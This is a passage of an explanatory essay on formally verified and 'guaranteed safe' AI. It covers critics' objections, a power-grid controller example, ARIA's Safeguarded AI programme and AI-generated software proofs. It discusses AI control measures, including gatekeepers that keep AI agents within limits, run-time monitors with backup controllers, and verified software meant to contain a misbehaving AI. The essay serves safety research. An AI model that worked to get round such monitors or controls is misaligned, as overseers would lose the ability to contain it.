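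Writing the specification for the whole system rather than for one component sometimes helps. Nobody can formally define which camera images contain a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to define in terms of positions. The proof still needs an error bound for the vision network, as in the previous section.

The earlier sections offer two ways to avoid the problem of network size, the filter and the held-out test. A filter needs a plant model and a specification. A held-out test on the real system needs no plant model, but it still needs a clear rule for deciding whether each run passed.

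### The critics' case

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly object to the world model and the specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts that AI may help prove theorems but argues mainly that a proof applies to a system of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but that check did not cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk in the analysis Dickson cites. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail even with no software failures.

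Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need to predict its effects on the human body. In 2022, a state-of-the-art simulation covered 20 minutes of a single minimal cell's life, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting state. Mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same resolution would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

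Another of Dickson's objections applies even when the model is good. Someone who buys a DNA synthesizer with a proof of safety can check the proof, but can't easily check that the machine matches the one in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet is in a worse position, because the provider could be running a different system.

### The proponents' replies

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Their framework doesn't require a complete or certain world model. Where human behaviour is unpredictable, the model can list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to prove safety for all of them. Control engineers treat the disturbance w the same way. However, a set wide enough to include everything people might do may leave no action that the verifier can prove safe.

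They also argue that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This argument has a gap, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. Neural controllers show the same imbalance. Verifiers found violations in the airplane benchmark within seconds, while some safety proofs took an hour or never finished.

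Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. Methods still differ in which assumptions they need. A held-out test on real hardware relies on future conditions resembling the test conditions, but it does not need the plant's equations to be right.

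A reader of Dickson's essay also objected that it attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That could be a check against a fixed list, which requires no simulation of the body but would miss any dangerous sequence not on the list. However, their paper also proposes an AI agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set bound. Dickson's objection applies much more strongly to this second proposal than to the first.

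Ammann, a leading proponent, now largely agrees with Dickson about the problem of matching a proof to a machine. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme based on the framework, that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question "and not some other system". She treats this as an open problem that cryptography and supply-chain security might help solve.

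### Balancing a power grid

Electricity grids are a fairer test than the human body because engineers have good equations for them and their operating limits are written down. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the British programme, used grid balancing as a leading example in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). According to ARIA, balancing the British grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so saving 1% would have been worth £70 million.

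A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose that the rotating machines on a 50 Hz grid store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy. If y is the drop in frequency in hertz, w the power lost in gigawatts and u the reserve power that the controller adds, then to a good approximation

ẏ = (w − u)/6.

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 0.5. Without a response, a loss of 1 gigawatt breaks this limit in three seconds. The barrier condition from the previous section requires only that the frequency not fall further when y = 0.5, so it holds if u ≥ w there. If the world model limits w to 1 gigawatt, any controller that delivers 1 gigawatt at y = 0.5 keeps y within the limit forever. For a neural controller with other inputs, such as wind forecasts, the verifier has to prove a single lower bound on the output that holds for all values of those inputs. If the reserve takes one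 second to respond, the frequency can drop by another 1/6 Hz in the meantime, so the controller has to call for full power by y = 1/3.

This proof is easy, and the network's size matters little. The most important number is the 1-gigawatt limit on w. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British transmission line, and two large generators disconnected at nearly the same time, removing almost 1.4 gigawatts of supply. The operator was holding about 1 gigawatt of fast reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic systems cut off about a million customers. In the simple model, with w = 1.4 and u = 1, the frequency keeps falling by 0.07 Hz per second after it passes the limit.

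The blackout supports both sides. The critics are right that a correct proof would not have prevented it, because the world model excluded what happened. But a published standard defined the excluded case with an explicit number, so regulators could examine it afterwards and decide whether more reserve was worth the expense, as the proponents argue.

The risk of model error also accumulates over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. A year of grid control with one-second steps has about 31.5 million steps. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the guaranteed probability of a safe year is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, too low to be useful. A 99% guarantee requires ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Establishing that bound from data alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 300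 years of operation with no model errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving the AI for short periods and verifying it again before each renewal. At ε = 10⁻⁶, one hour is safe with probability at least 99.6%. However, the hourly risks add up to the same annual risk unless each renewal corrects the model. They also propose a monitor that looks for signs that the model is wrong and a backup controller that can take over. These help if the monitor detects the error before damage occurs, but after a sudden loss of two generators there are only seconds to detect it and switch controllers.

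A real grid also has far more than one state variable. A model with 100 generators needs at least 200, while the closed-loop proofs for neural controllers stop at about 12. Convex methods can handle hundreds of variables if the model and the fast controller are linear. A practical design might therefore keep the fast controller linear and let the AI propose schedules for the hours ahead. A conventional program would check each schedule against the grid's limits before anyone uses it.

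### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million over four years. The original aim was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to make sure other AI agents stayed within agreed limits in a given application. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* describes a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and use it to produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organization to develop the machine learning for this.

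In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the competition. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that commercial models would soon have many of the capabilities the award was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen a winner.

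Ammann, who directed the programme by May 2026, moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Her thesis also scales back the gatekeeper aim. ARIA had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified gatekeepers, but she now thinks timely international agreement is less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In December 2026, ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team then tries to break the software. The page lists the earlier call for gatekeeper applications in energy networks and clinical trials as archived.

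The programme still includes controllers. Ammann lists energy among the later applications and describes systems in which the engineer certifies a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller together. This is essentially the safety-filter design from the previous section.

Neural certificates, the learned Lyapunov and barrier functions of the earlier sections, are also central to the thesis. Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. Proving directly that the network keeps the grid stable may be infeasible, but an AI might find a certificate that implies stability. Her tools would store such certificates and any counterexamples next to the models they concern, so that AI agents could use both in the next search.

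### Finding a certificate and checking it

Ammann's plan relies on her claim that a certificate can be "checked far more cheaply than it can be found". If so, engineers can let an untrusted AI system search for certificates, because a small, trusted program will reject its mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point, and note that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, so people have to understand the checker but not the proof.

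The asymmetry does hold for formal mathematical proofs. A formal proof breaks the argument into small steps, and the checker goes through them one at a time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote 13 million lines of proof in the language Lean in 11 days. A computer checked the whole proof, so nobody had to read it to know it was correct.

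Convex certificates are cheap to check too. For the two-variable linear plant in the section on Lyapunov functions, V(x) = x₁² + 8x₂² falls at each step by

0.75x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂².

This is positive away from the origin because 0.75 · 2 is greater than 1. With 1,000 state variables, the equivalent matrix test requires a few hundred million arithmetic operations, which take less than a second on a laptop.

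With neural certificates, by contrast, the verifier has to prove an inequality at every state in a continuous region. For both of Yang and colleagues' quadrotors, one with lidar and one without, verification took much longer than training. Checking these certificates was therefore harder than finding them, whereas Ammann's plan assumes that checking is easier.

Training for verifiability can restore the asymmetry, as it did for Shi and colleagues' six-variable quadrotor. An AI system that searches for certificates could likewise aim for ones that are easy to check. But Yarbrough and colleagues showed that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, which limits how far this can go. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt, some valid certificates have no short proof of any kind.

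The verifier could also record every piece of the state space and the bound that holds there, so that a small program can check the proof. Each entry would be simple to check, and many could be checked at once, but the proof for the lidar quadrotor would have 2.7 billion entries. Such records would still be valuable because an independent checker could catch a false proof, and most of the tools in the 2026 verification competition returned at least one faulty result.

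### Proving what the AI produces

With the move toward cybersecurity, engineers prove that a piece of software the AI wrote or analysed has a stated property, rather than that the AI itself is safe. The AI's size therefore no longer matters. The software has a precise meaning and its environment is a computer, so the plant model is far simpler than a model of society.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take years. For example, the verified seL4 operating-system kernel, which later withstood professional attackers when it ran on a helicopter, took 20 person-years to verify.

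The project started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many generated inputs and look for crashes. Claude converted each test into a theorem that the program does not crash on any input up to a set size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 test programs with inputs under 64 megabytes, running on a model of a RISC-V processor with Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions.

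Testing could not establish this, because even a 16-byte input has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 10²² years. The theorem covers every input in its range, including the ones an attacker would choose.

The proofs rely on the same idea as a barrier certificate. Suppose a program writes to a 64-byte block of memory and uses a counter i to track its position. The counter starts at 0, and the program writes a byte and adds 1 to i only while i is less than 64. The condition 0 ≤ i ≤ 64, called a *loop invariant*, holds at the start, and each pass through the loop preserves it, so the program never writes outside the block. Like a forward-invariant set, a loop invariant lets us prove a property of every step by checking one arbitrary step.

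OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Software of this size may be easier to verify than a small neural network because programmers build it from parts that have separate purposes and can each have their own invariant. A trained network's weights seldom divide into such parts.

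Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved deeper properties of a single program, the library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. Their theorems include *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines, which would still fill about 500 printed pages.

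### What the software proofs leave uncovered

As proofs become easier to produce, errors in the specification matter more. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it. But the checker can't reject a specification for omitting something important. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Ammann expects the same shift, and part of her programme develops ways for people to inspect specifications for hidden assumptions and missing cases.

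For the 123 libraries, the specification is mostly that the program doesn't crash. A library that checks digital signatures could meet that specification and still accept a forged signature. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such *logic bugs* break unwritten rules about how the software should behave and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Claude could prove more about zlib, a compression program in the Linux kernel, because zlib, unlike most software, has a published standard that defines its data format.

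A specification can also come from existing code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a program in one language and automatically generates the conditions a correct translation must satisfy. This works well for translation, but a faithful translation will also reproduce any logic bugs in the original program.

A proof also applies only to the type of machine it models. A proof about code for a RISC-V processor does not cover the same library compiled for the x86 processors in most laptops and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what he believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running under Linux, and notes that x86 is notably harder to model. Faulty or tampered hardware can violate the assumptions behind any of these proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues cite attacks that compromised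 verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware.

The largest gap is the AI system itself. A proof that a library never crashes does not limit what Claude does in its next task, or with access to email or a bank account. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He adds that giving up general-purpose AI in favour of verified tools would be uncompetitive. Verified software can still limit the damage from a misbehaving AI by making the systems around it harder to break into, which is now the main purpose of ARIA's programme.

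Max Tegmark proposes a way to prove properties of the AI itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes training a network to add numbers, automatically extracting the algorithm it learned as Python code, and proving that the code adds all numbers correctly. The proven code could then replace the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition has an obvious specification. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that extraction may be much harder for a capable system, because a program that plays chess well is far more complicated than the rules of chess. Even if extraction succeeded for a chatbot, proving that the code never gives harmful advice would still require a formal definition of harmful advice.
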